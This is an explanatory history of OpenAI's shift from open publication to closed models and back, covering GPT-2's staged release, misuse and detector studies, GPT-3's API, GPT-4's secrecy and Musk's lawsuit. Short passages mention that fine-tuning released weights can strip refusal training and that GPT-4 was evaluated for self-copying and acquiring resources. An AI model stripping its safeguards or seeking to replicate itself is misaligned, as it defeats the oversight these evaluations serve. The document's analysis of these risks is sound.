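# OpenAI's retreat from openness and its return to open-weight release

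## From the founding promise to the staged release of GPT-2 (2015–2019)

OpenAI is an AI company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and told the public that it would share its work. In 2019 it held back a language model called GPT-2, then published it in stages over nine months. It kept its later flagship models closed, and in August 2025 it again published language models for anyone to download. Whether the company broke a promise depends partly on what "open" means for an AI model, because a model can be open in one sense but not in another.

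### What a developer can share

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion of them. Training is expensive, but the finished weights can be copied for almost nothing.

If a developer publishes only a paper, outsiders can study and criticise the method, and with enough money, computing power and detail they can build something similar, but they cannot run the original. An application programming interface (API) lets them use the original by sending text to the developer's servers and getting the model's output back, but the developer can log requests, turn customers away or switch the model off. OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 this way in 2020.

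With open weights, by contrast, outsiders download the model itself. Anyone who has a copy can run it privately, examine its internals, pass it on, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new text to change its behaviour. The developer cannot recall it. Open source in the strict sense also includes the training data and code under a free licence, so that others can check how the developer made the model and reproduce it.

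People use "open" and "open source" loosely. Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?* counts any model with freely available and modifiable weights as open source, but notes that some researchers also require the training data. *Open for Business* (2023), a paper on the politics of openness in AI, describes "open" as often closer to "aspiration or marketing" than to a technical term.

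A developer can also withdraw access only as long as it keeps the weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, planning to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked them after 12 days.

### The promise and its qualification

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015. In the passage that Fortune (2015) quoted that day, the founders wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", as papers, blog posts or code, and that the organisation would share any patents with the world. This is a broad commitment to open research. It is also softer than people later remembered: encouragement is not an obligation, and the passage does not mention trained models. A safety condition was there from the start as well. The founders wanted AI to be "as broadly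 and evenly distributed as is possible safely", in words that MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) picked out. (The certificate of incorporation and a 2016 email from the co-founder Ilya Sutskever later became evidence of what the founders had meant, in Musk's lawsuit.)

The Charter of 2018, which set out the principles by which OpenAI would pursue its mission, turned that condition into a forecast. Jack Clark (2018) attached the recently published Charter to his testimony to Congress for OpenAI that April. In it OpenAI said that it published most of its research but expected that safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while it would share more safety and policy research. The Charter did not specify when a concern was serious enough to limit publication, or name anyone outside OpenAI to judge. In the same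 year OpenAI cut a line from its mission statement about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", a change the programmer Simon Willison noticed when he compared successive versions.

So anyone who read the Charter had warning. Ten months later OpenAI acted on it.

### Nine months, four models

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model was a larger version of the earlier GPT, with more than ten times as many parameters. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, chosen because Reddit users had posted links to them that other users upvoted. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. On subjects common in its training data, about half its attempts were reasonable. Its errors included descriptions of fires burning under water.

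OpenAI listed four ways people might abuse a model like GPT-2: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. Because of these risks, it withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset, and published only a paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It quoted the Charter's sentence about reduced publishing and suggested that the concerns it foresaw there might be starting to appear. It called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

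| Date in 2019 | Largest version with public weights | Versions still withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 355 million, 774 million, 1.5 billion |
| May | 355 million | 774 million and 1.5 billion (shared with selected partners) |
| 20 August | 774 million | 1.5 billion (shared with selected partners) |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | none |

OpenAI at first said the two smaller GPT-2 models had 117 million and 345 million parameters, but acknowledged in the notes to its *gpt-2* code repository that it had miscounted.

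The phrase "staged release" dates from May. Under this policy, OpenAI would publish successively larger versions of GPT-2 and use the time between releases to look for harm, while outside research groups studied the larger versions under a legal agreement. In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described the May policy as a revised stance. When OpenAI referred in November to its "original staged release plan", it made the policy sound slightly more planned than it had been.

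OpenAI's *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019), published on 20 August, named four such partners: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. OpenAI warned that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to publish the last model. Neither did, and OpenAI released the full model on 5 November with "all associated code and model weights", the technology site Synced (2019) reported. The release did not include the training set, of which OpenAI had published only a sample in May, so GPT-2 was open-weight but not open-source in the strict sense.

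### The evidence OpenAI gathered

Irene Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI and its partner institutions reported the findings in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, which they published in August 2019 and revised that November.

The Cornell researchers tested whether people believe GPT-2's text. In their first study, as OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person generated the samples and periodically selected some to show readers, as a disinformation team might, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's output. For the November decision, the team compared model sizes by having readers score credibility out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

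OpenAI treated the small final gain, 0.19 of a point, as a reason to publish the full model. That reasoning is fair but incomplete, because the scores rose more, by 0.65, between the second model and the third. OpenAI had already released the third model in August, and its post announcing that release said the first Cornell results had made it more cautious about releasing language models.

Detection got harder as the models grew. A simple statistical classifier based on the frequencies of words and word pairs distinguished the smallest model's output from human text with 88% accuracy, but the largest model's with only 74%, where guessing would score 50%. These figures are for text sampled from the model's whole vocabulary. When sampling was limited to the most likely words at each step, which leaves a more regular pattern, accuracy fell much less, from 97% to 93%. OpenAI then built a stronger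 detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an existing language model, to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from the text GPT-2 was trained on, and it reached about 95% accuracy.

An accuracy of 95% is far too low for a deployed detector. If one in every hundred posts on a site is synthetic, and the detector errs 5% of the time on synthetic and genuine posts alike, then out of a million posts it catches 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes and wrongly flags 49,500 genuine ones. Roughly five in six flagged posts are therefore genuine. OpenAI estimated in August that a deployed system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. It published the 95% detector anyway as a research aid, admitting that this would also help people trying to evade it.

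To study deliberate abuse, the Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 on material from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism). The resulting models produced synthetic propaganda for each. Automatic detectors did poorly on the output, though the group thought the detectors could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The group showed that extremists could generate propaganda this way, but did not test whether it would persuade anyone whom existing human-written propaganda had not.

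Finally, OpenAI looked for actual misuse of GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues grouped potential abusers by skill and money, from amateurs, through groups able to build a working malicious product, to state-backed teams, which they regarded as the hardest to monitor. On public forums, they found people discussing misuse but no evidence of anyone doing it. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding, and the researchers attributed their interest to press coverage of the February announcement. In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but cautioned that it could not be aware of every threat.

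### The objections

Many researchers were angry in February, and their loudest complaint was about publicity. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, which is normal practice, and The Next Web traced the wave of stories about dangerous AI that appeared simultaneously on 14 February to that briefing. *Wired*'s headline called the model too dangerous to make public, a stronger claim than OpenAI's own. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, called the affair a "win-win-win" for the company because it had done good work, gained an inflated reputation for it, and got a chance to talk about saving the world. Another researcher, Anima Anandkumar, told Clark that "what you are doing is opposite of open". Packt Hub collected both tweets. Zachary Lipton wrote, in a post that Zeus News reproduced, that "slightly bigger, slightly more coherent" was a fair description of the breakthrough.

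OpenAI could have enjoyed the attention and still been right to withhold the model. Anandkumar's other charge, that OpenAI had thwarted reproducibility, is stronger, because other scientists could not check the results of a model they could neither run nor exactly rebuild.

Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, gave the most careful early treatment, a day after the announcement. He estimated from the model's size that anyone could train a copy in a month for about $50,000 of rented computing, or perhaps double that allowing for mistakes. A delay would therefore give the world a couple of months or more to prepare, which he thought valuable. But the attacker he feared most, a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, could easily afford $100,000, while small organisations that wanted to study the model and build defences could not,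 and he ended undecided about the delay.

Others took a firm position for or against release. The online magazine The Gradient published a plea for release, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, and a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. The reply rejected the comparison with Photoshop, which people had also once feared, arguing that fakery had never been so easy and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

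Howard's arithmetic held up. In August, after the 774-million release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter replica with its weights. In the accompanying post, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the computing at about $50,000, which Google had donated, and said that the students had no previous experience in language modelling. They rebuilt the dataset from Reddit links and adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. On most test sets their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. They had tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers about details, without success. (Their dataset, OpenWebText, had a long afterlife: Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported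 a surge of interest once chatbots took off.)

The students argued that delaying release works only if replication is hard, and they had just shown that it was not. Their result is a little weaker than it looks, because they used Grover's public code and the text encoder OpenAI had released with its small models. But any other group could have used both too.

Cohen also told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for spotting their own output. OpenAI had partly addressed this objection in May by publishing about 250,000 samples from each of the four model sizes for each sampling method, which gave people building detectors the full model's output to train on. But they could not fine-tune the full model and test their detectors on its output, and OpenAI's own findings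 suggested that fine-tuning made detection worse.

OpenAI had already answered the charge of futility in February, when it wrote that others could reproduce the model and that it wanted only to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion. By August it had spoken to more than five groups with replicas, and none had published one at full size before the Brown students did. Connor Leahy, who had trained his own, decided against releasing it, though he conceded in an *Addendum* that his metric code was flawed and his copy was not identical to OpenAI's. The Grover team also held back its larger models. By November, however, other developers had published models larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI said it was keeping to its schedule to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". Its reason was now to set norms for later models, no longer to keep GPT-2 from spammers.

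### Did the caution work?

The lack of misuse could mean that the delay prevented harm or that there was little harm to prevent. Either would explain the quiet spring and summer. But if GPT-2 was dangerous and only OpenAI's restraint kept the danger in check, abuse should have risen after August, when the Brown replica made full-size weights public, and again after November.

OpenAI's monitoring covers barely ten weeks of that period, which is too short to show much. Clark (2024) took a longer view in *Import AI 375*, written after he had moved to the rival developer Anthropic. He wrote that every misuse on the February list did eventually happen, but mostly with "significantly better AI systems that came out far later", and with less severe effects so far than he had expected. Clark had helped make the original case, and his account fits the second reading much better than the first.

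Serious misuse could certainly have gone unseen, because the detectors were weak and state-backed groups are good at hiding. But such misuse would do little to justify withholding the model, since a state-backed group could have found $50,000 and trained its own copy. The delay did shut out amateurs, but they were also the easiest to watch, and OpenAI found them only talking about misuse.

The better defence of the decision rests on what OpenAI knew in February 2019. It could release the model later if the fears proved unfounded, but it could not undo a release. That made it reasonable to spend nine months finding out, even if the fears came to nothing. Clark regrets how OpenAI used the time and made its argument. He noted that it had run a study on synthetic news but no experiment to support a claim such as the one about impersonation. He also suspects that withholding the model provoked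 more replications than simply releasing it would have, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. That is hard to test, and one of his examples is Grover, whose developers copied the staged approach instead of defying it.

OpenAI's trial of staged release had a gap, because the company said that bad findings might halt the sequence but never said how bad they would have to be. The Middlebury group then showed that extremists could use the model for propaganda, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. That may have been the right decision, but without a threshold set in advance, it is hard to know what findings would have changed it.

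Falling training costs would have undermined a longer restriction anyway. Clark estimated that a training run costing perhaps $50,000 in 2019 cost about $250 five years later, and Willison (2024) reported that the smallest version could be reproduced in 90 minutes for $20. Clark also concluded that he and his colleagues had misjudged who would misuse the technology. They had pictured an "evil OpenAI", an adversary as skilled as themselves, but few such adversaries existed. Misuse grew when products such as ChatGPT, which people can use without having the weights, made the technology simple to operate.

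## Why OpenAI kept its later language models closed (2020–2023)

OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights in stages, but it kept the weights of its successor, GPT-3, private. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. From June 2020 outsiders could use it only through an API, at first in a private trial. OpenAI also kept the weights private for ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, and GPT-4, which followed in March 2023.

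### The case for an API

In the post announcing its API, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the underlying models. First, selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so expensive to run that few besides larger companies could have used the weights, whereas an API would make the models accessible to small businesses. Third, an API would let OpenAI respond to misuse. OpenAI could not predict what people would build with the models, so it felt "inherently safer to release them via an API and broaden access over time" than to publish models it could not take back.

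The cost of running the model made an API useful to small firms, but OpenAI could have sold them access and still let universities and large companies download the weights. The reasons to keep the weights private were revenue and misuse. A competitor with the weights could host the same model and undercut OpenAI's price, and OpenAI could not revoke a download if someone misused the model.

OpenAI had substantial control over misuse. It reviewed each customer's application before it could go live, and was most wary of those that let users generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It said it would cut off anyone who used the model for spam, harassment, deception or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). With GPT-2, it had had to judge the risk for all users in advance. But researchers now needed permission too. Tens of thousands applied to the academic access programme, which OpenAI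 began with "a very limited number of researchers".

OpenAI (2024) later told a US government inquiry into open weights that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-4 and an earlier model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI would not have had the control to stop them if they had run the models on their own hardware. It did not say how much the models had helped the hackers. Still, withholding weights was a greater obstacle to hostile states by then than in 2019, when one could have trained its own GPT-2 for about $50,000. By 2024, OpenAI put the cost of creating highly capable models at hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

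### What Microsoft's exclusive licence covered

On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before and hosted the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. In its own post that day, OpenAI (2020) did not use the word "exclusive" but wrote that Microsoft would have GPT-3 "for their own products and services" and that the deal would not affect API customers.

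A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that "exclusive" meant "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model" (*Microsoft Lands Exclusive License for OpenAI's Astonishing GPT-3 Model*). So other companies could keep building products with GPT-3 through the API, but only Microsoft got access to its code. Microsoft put the model into Power Apps, a tool for making software without programming, where it turns plain-language requests into formulas.

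The deal is compatible with a concern about misuse, since one large partner is easier to supervise than the whole public. But it gave OpenAI another commercial reason not to publish the weights, because publishing them would have made an exclusive licence nearly worthless. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that OpenAI "should be renamed ClosedAI". Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told GeekWire that OpenAI had to become more commercial to compete with corporate laboratories, and that he did not begrudge it for doing so.

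### What OpenAI still released

OpenAI kept its main language models closed but still released some other work openly. In January 2021 it published the code and weights of CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits an image. In 2022 it published Whisper, which transcribes speech and translates it into English. OpenAI counted both among its state-of-the-art models. It also released Triton, a programming language for graphics chips.

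Neither CLIP nor Whisper was open source in the strict sense. In CLIP's *Model Card*, OpenAI ruled out releasing the dataset. For Whisper, it published the models and the code to run them, but not the 680,000 hours of training audio. OpenAI also withheld the full 3.5-billion-parameter version of its image generator GLIDE. It published a 300-million-parameter version, which The Decoder described as trained on heavily filtered data and unable to draw people.

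OpenAI released CLIP and Whisper, which interpret what people give them, but withheld GPT-3 and the full GLIDE, which produce new text and images. That pattern fits a worry about misuse, because propagandists want generators, but it fits a commercial motive just as well, because generators were what OpenAI had to sell. OpenAI did accept some risk with CLIP. It declared surveillance and facial recognition "always out-of-scope", but had no practical way to stop anyone who had downloaded the weights from using them for either purpose.

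### What the GPT-4 report left out

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights but described the model in detail in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld most of those details as well.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 175 billion | withheld |
| Training data | named datasets, with the size and share of each | "publicly available data" and licensed data, without a breakdown |
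| Computing used in training | published | withheld |
| Weights | withheld | withheld |

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) is the source for GPT-3's data, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the source for the GPT-4 column. The 2023 report also omits GPT-4's architecture, hardware and training method. Even a graph comparing GPT-4 with smaller models shows the computing they used only as a fraction of GPT-4's, without the actual amounts.

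OpenAI explained all this in one sentence, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It promised to share more with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. The rest of the report was long and included many exam results and a substantial account of risks. OpenAI also open-sourced Evals, its software for testing models, though *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023), a survey of chatbots' openness, described Evals as primarily benefiting the company.

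### What Sutskever said

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, expanded on that sentence in an interview with The Verge on 15 March 2023, the day after the launch. As Vincent reported in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, Sutskever called both reasons "self evident". He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to make, and many others wanted to build the same thing. Safety, he said, was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but would become a salient one as models grew more powerful and it became easy to do great harm with them.

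He made his best-known remark when asked the broader question of why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," he said. He argued that if AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can learn any intellectual task a person can) was going to be "extremely, unbelievably potent", open-sourcing it was a bad idea. He expected this to be "completely obvious to everyone" in a few years.

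Quoted alone, "we were wrong" sounds as if OpenAI had closed GPT-4 because it was too dangerous to share. Sutskever was saying that the early policy was wrong for the systems OpenAI eventually expected to build, whereas rivals were the main reason for secrecy at the time. He told Fortune the same thing that day: Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, gave the primary reason as "it is simply a competitive environment". (The change of mind was also less sudden than it sounded, since Sutskever had already defended becoming less open in a 2016 email.)

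### Whether the argument covers GPT-4

Sutskever set out his reasoning more fully in a talk at Stanford that April, which the university published as Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Openness keeps power from concentrating in the hands of the few companies that build AI, and a world where only a few control a very powerful technology is undesirable.
2. AI will eventually become powerful enough to act on a large scale by itself. His example was a system that, on request, sets up a biological research laboratory, does the paperwork, hires the technicians and runs the experiments.
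3. There is therefore some level of capability, open to debate, below which open-sourcing is "a great thing" and above which it is "obviously irresponsible".

This reasoning supports keeping GPT-4 closed only if GPT-4 was above the level, and Sutskever did not think it was. When the interviewer asked whether this reasoning or money had driven the decision, he answered that current capability was "still not that high" and that the field was in a "competitive phase". So by his own principle, openness would have been the better policy for GPT-4, leaving aside the commercial cost.

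Sutskever did have a reason to care about the commercial cost. Large models need enormous amounts of computing, and donors to a non-profit don't get their money back, so OpenAI had turned to investors. That supports a coherent case for keeping GPT-4 closed, earning money from it, and using the money to build later systems safely. But this is a case for funding OpenAI, and it works only if OpenAI ought to be among the few companies that build those systems. Sutskever had just conceded that control by a few was itself a danger.

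OpenAI's tests mostly supported his modest view of GPT-4. Expert testers found that it could shorten research on unconventional weapons, in some cases by several hours, but its answers were often too vague or inaccurate to use. The testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. It performed poorly at building exploits for software flaws. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, found it ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources. A year later OpenAI wrote that "even our most capable current models are not rated as especially risky".

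These tests do not show whether the weights would have been safe to publish, because the Alignment Research Center could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version. Anyone with the weights could have fine-tuned the final version and undone the training that made GPT-4 refuse harmful requests. So OpenAI had the same precautionary reason to withhold the weights as it had with GPT-2 in February 2019.

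Concern about misuse does not justify withholding the technical details, since knowing how many parameters GPT-4 has would not help someone write phishing emails. The details might help a rival developer a good deal, though, and OpenAI had a safety argument available for withholding them. It used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that competition could lead companies to lower their safety standards and build dangerous systems sooner. Keeping methods secret might slow that competition.

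This concern is hard to distinguish from a wish to stay ahead, because either could motivate the same secrecy. The launch of GPT-4 is a better test, because slowing the race there would have meant giving something up. OpenAI had asked forecasters with good track records how different launch plans would affect acceleration, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and other preparation, which counts in its favour, but it did not wait the further six. Given that decision and Sutskever's own ranking of the reasons, the safety case for hiding GPT-4's details looks secondary at best.

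### The objections

The most practical complaint was that outsiders could no longer check the model. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the AI company Nomic AI, told Vincent that people could not judge where GPT-4 would fail without knowing its training data. He compared the model to a self-driving car that had never been trained in snow. William Falcon, who created the programming tool PyTorch Lightning, said OpenAI had every right as a business to make this decision, but asked how researchers could suggest fixes for a model they could not examine.

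Training data matters when judging test scores because a model that has already seen an exam's questions may recall the answers, so its score overstates its ability. *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (2023) called it "virtually impossible" to verify what a closed model's training set contains. OpenAI checked GPT-4 for this problem and found that some exam questions had been in the training data. It reported the lower of the scores with and without those questions, and dropped another test, BIG-bench, because parts of it had been included in the training data by accident. These checks were careful, but outsiders could not verify them.

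The loss also grew with time. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the whole series, describes the documentation of later models as fragmented across launch posts, model pages and system cards (reports on a model's risks and safeguards). Researchers often cannot tell whether a new model is better because of its design, its data, a bigger training budget or the tools around it.

Sutskever agreed that there was "merit" in the claim that open models help people develop safeguards, and said that more would be learned if more people studied them. He replied that OpenAI gave selected institutions access. Such access helps, but OpenAI chose the institutions and what they could do, as the limits on the Alignment Research Center's tests show.

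Others suspected that OpenAI was also trying to avoid copyright lawsuits, a motive it had not mentioned. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it under copyright, and publishing a list of sources makes it easier for people to sue. When Vincent asked about this, Sutskever said that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether the data was definitely free of pirated material. His silence does not prove anything, but legal risk would explain OpenAI's secrecy about its data better than its secrecy about model size.

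*Opening up ChatGPT* went further and called safety a "pretext for closedness", arguing that the concern was hard to take seriously from companies whose public products were already doing harm. This argument is weak because a product that does some harm through an API can do much more once nobody can control it. Sutskever's admission that competition came first is better evidence that safety was a pretext, but it would be an odd admission if OpenAI was using safety as a cover story. Safety could also be a sound reason for keeping the models closed even if that suited OpenAI.

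This is partly why Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that independent third parties should have a larger role in judging whether to release a model, which OpenAI was still doing for its own products in 2023. She thought OpenAI's reasons for withholding details were good, but worried about the centralisation of power.

Sutskever's forecast of what people would come to believe fared badly. Less than two years later, Altman said that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" on openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). Sutskever could still be right, though, that nobody should publish a system able to run a biological laboratory on its own.

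## Openness in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (2024–2026)

Elon Musk co-chaired OpenAI until February 2018 and was one of its largest early donors. On 29 February 2024, almost a year after GPT-4 came out, he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in a California state court. The dispute was mainly about whether OpenAI could turn from a charity into a business. But Musk also alleged that OpenAI had promised to share its technology, and that allegation made the founders' private emails about openness public.

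### The promise Musk alleged

Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, said that he, Altman and Brockman had reached a "Founding Agreement" in 2015. The new laboratory would be a non-profit developing AGI for humanity, and it "would be open-source, balancing only countervailing safety considerations". It would not keep its technology secret "for proprietary commercial reasons". Under the agreement as Musk described it, OpenAI could withhold a model because it was dangerous, but not because a rival might copy it. This rule is much more specific than anything in OpenAI's 2015 announcement.

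Musk pieced the agreement together from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, its public announcement and emails between the founders. He attached no single signed document with its terms.

Musk dated the breach to 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. He argued that OpenAI had kept its word with GPT-2 by releasing the full model, but did not mention that it had first withheld that model for nine months. GPT-3 fit his argument less well, because OpenAI had kept the weights private and licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft. Musk argued that OpenAI had still published a paper detailed enough for others to build similar models, and that the licence covered only technology short of AGI. With GPT-4, by contrast, he said OpenAI had withheld the technical details too and put a "paywall" between the model and the public. He alleged that OpenAI kept the details secret more for commercial reasons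 than for safety, which Sutskever had more or less told reporters in 2023.

This means Musk used "open-source" loosely. If a good paper was enough for GPT-3, the promise did not require open weights, let alone the training data and code. The complaint about a paywall is also hard to reconcile with his leniency about GPT-3, since OpenAI charged for that model too.

Musk asked the court to make OpenAI "continue to follow" its "long-standing practice of making AI research and technology" available to the public, but he did not ask specifically for GPT-4's weights. He also wanted a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI, which would have put it outside Microsoft's licence. Fortune (2024) reported in March that OpenAI's lawyers had called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent".

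Musk dropped the state case a few months later without giving a reason, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk files new lawsuit against OpenAI over for-profit shift* (2024). On 5 August 2024 he sued again in federal court, on fifteen counts. The first was promissory fraud, which means making a promise without intending to keep it. In the state case, open-sourcing had been a term of an agreement. Musk's federal *Complaint* (2024) presents it as part of a deception. It alleges that Altman won him over with a non-profit that would "decentralize its technology by making it open source", and that all of this was "the hook for Altman's long con".

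Under the new fraud theory, Musk no longer needed to prove a binding contract, but he did need to show that Altman and Brockman had deceived him and that he had relied on what they told him. He kept contract claims further down the list, and Fortune (2024) reported in October that he still wanted the court to make OpenAI open-source its research findings. By November, when *First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) added his AI company, xAI, as a plaintiff, the suit had grown to 26 counts. OpenAI later complained that this was Musk's fourth attempt in less than a year to reframe his claims.

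### The certificate of incorporation

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015, three days before it publicly announced itself. In the certificate, OpenAI pledged that it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

This sentence helps Musk because it puts open-sourcing into the legal document that created OpenAI. The word "technology" is also broader than the papers, blog posts, code and patents listed in the public announcement, and could well cover trained models. A later article of the certificate dedicates OpenAI's property "irrevocably" to the purposes in the article that contains this sentence.

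But "seek to" commits OpenAI only to trying, and the certificate doesn't define "when applicable." The phrase could mean when sharing is safe, when it is lawful, or whenever the directors think it useful. Musk's version of the promise allows secrecy only for safety and not for commercial reasons, while the certificate has no rule about either.

The next sentence gives Musk some support, because it states that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". Read with that sentence, "when applicable" can hardly allow an exception for personal enrichment. Still, a non-profit may sell things to fund its work, and keeping a model private for that purpose is not obviously private gain. The certificate also leaves open whom OpenAI owed anything to, since it is a filing with the state of Delaware, signed by the incorporator, Jonathan Levy, and not a contract with a donor.

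Musk's other early exhibit helps him less. In June 2015, Altman proposed that a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and Musk replied "Agree on all". The passage Musk relied on covers ownership, safety and individual empowerment, but not open-sourcing.

### The email of January 2016

Five days after the state suit, OpenAI (2024) published some of the founders' emails. InformationWeek's *OpenAI Claps Back at Musk Lawsuit, Releases Private Emails* dates one from Sutskever to Musk to 2 January 2016, when OpenAI was less than a month old. Sutskever wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He took OpenAI's name to mean that everybody should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup".

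OpenAI concluded that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The email is strong evidence for that narrow point, and it makes it very hard to believe that the founders had agreed to publish everything forever.

Musk's "Yup" is weaker evidence about the reasons for which OpenAI could close its models. He could agree that OpenAI should share less science as AI got closer without agreeing that it should withhold science to protect sales. His reply is therefore consistent with his 2024 allegation that safety was the only good reason for secrecy.

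In the main text of its post, OpenAI also cut Sutskever's sentence short. VentureBeat printed the rest, in which he called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term", for recruitment purposes. The full sentence is awkward for both sides. Musk can cite it to show that the founders meant to be open for some years, but a recruitment strategy isn't a promise to a donor. For OpenAI, if Sutskever, its chief scientist, saw openness that way within weeks of the launch, the public announcement looks less high-minded than it did at the time.

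Musk's claim that GPT-4 was already AGI made Sutskever's email more damaging to him. If Musk was right, AI had reached the stage Sutskever described, and Musk had agreed that OpenAI could be less open by then. But Sutskever did not think GPT-4 was very capable yet, so his email justified OpenAI's closing it only if "closer" could mean years in advance.

### What reached the jury

The federal case went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California. In March 2025 she declined to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company while the suit went on. Her reason, quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, was that whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust "remains a toss-up".

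A charitable trust arises when a donor gives property for a specific charitable purpose, and the recipient must use it for that purpose. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create one. In October OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reject the claim without a trial, arguing that there was no trust to enforce. Musk answered that he had attached two fundamental terms to his donations, as he had testified in a deposition. OpenAI had to be open source, and it had to remain a non-profit.

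On 15 January 2026, the judge sent the case towards trial in a ruling that FindLaw publishes as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She found a genuine dispute about whether Musk had attached those terms, without deciding that he had. In summarising the founding, she quoted the certificate's line on open source but left off the words that follow, "when applicable", which matter most to OpenAI. She also allowed two fraud claims to proceed, along with a claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of duty and a claim for unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that one ought in fairness to give back.

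Openness mattered most to the charitable-trust claim. The fraud claims relied on assurances that Altman and Brockman gave in late 2017 and early 2018, and the assurances the judge quotes are about staying a non-profit, not about open-sourcing.

Her order contains evidence for both sides on the open-source condition. Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, nearly all of it after he had agreed that OpenAI would become less open, which makes it harder to believe he was paying for permanent open-sourcing. But Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also thought donors had paid for something open. In a 2018 internal email, he wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded "an open effort" so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott was guessing at the donors' motives, but he had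 no reason to help Musk.

The order also describes a 2019 agreement that gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to commercialise one OpenAI model for a year, during which the model could not be open source. So before it released GPT-3, OpenAI had already agreed to keep a model closed.

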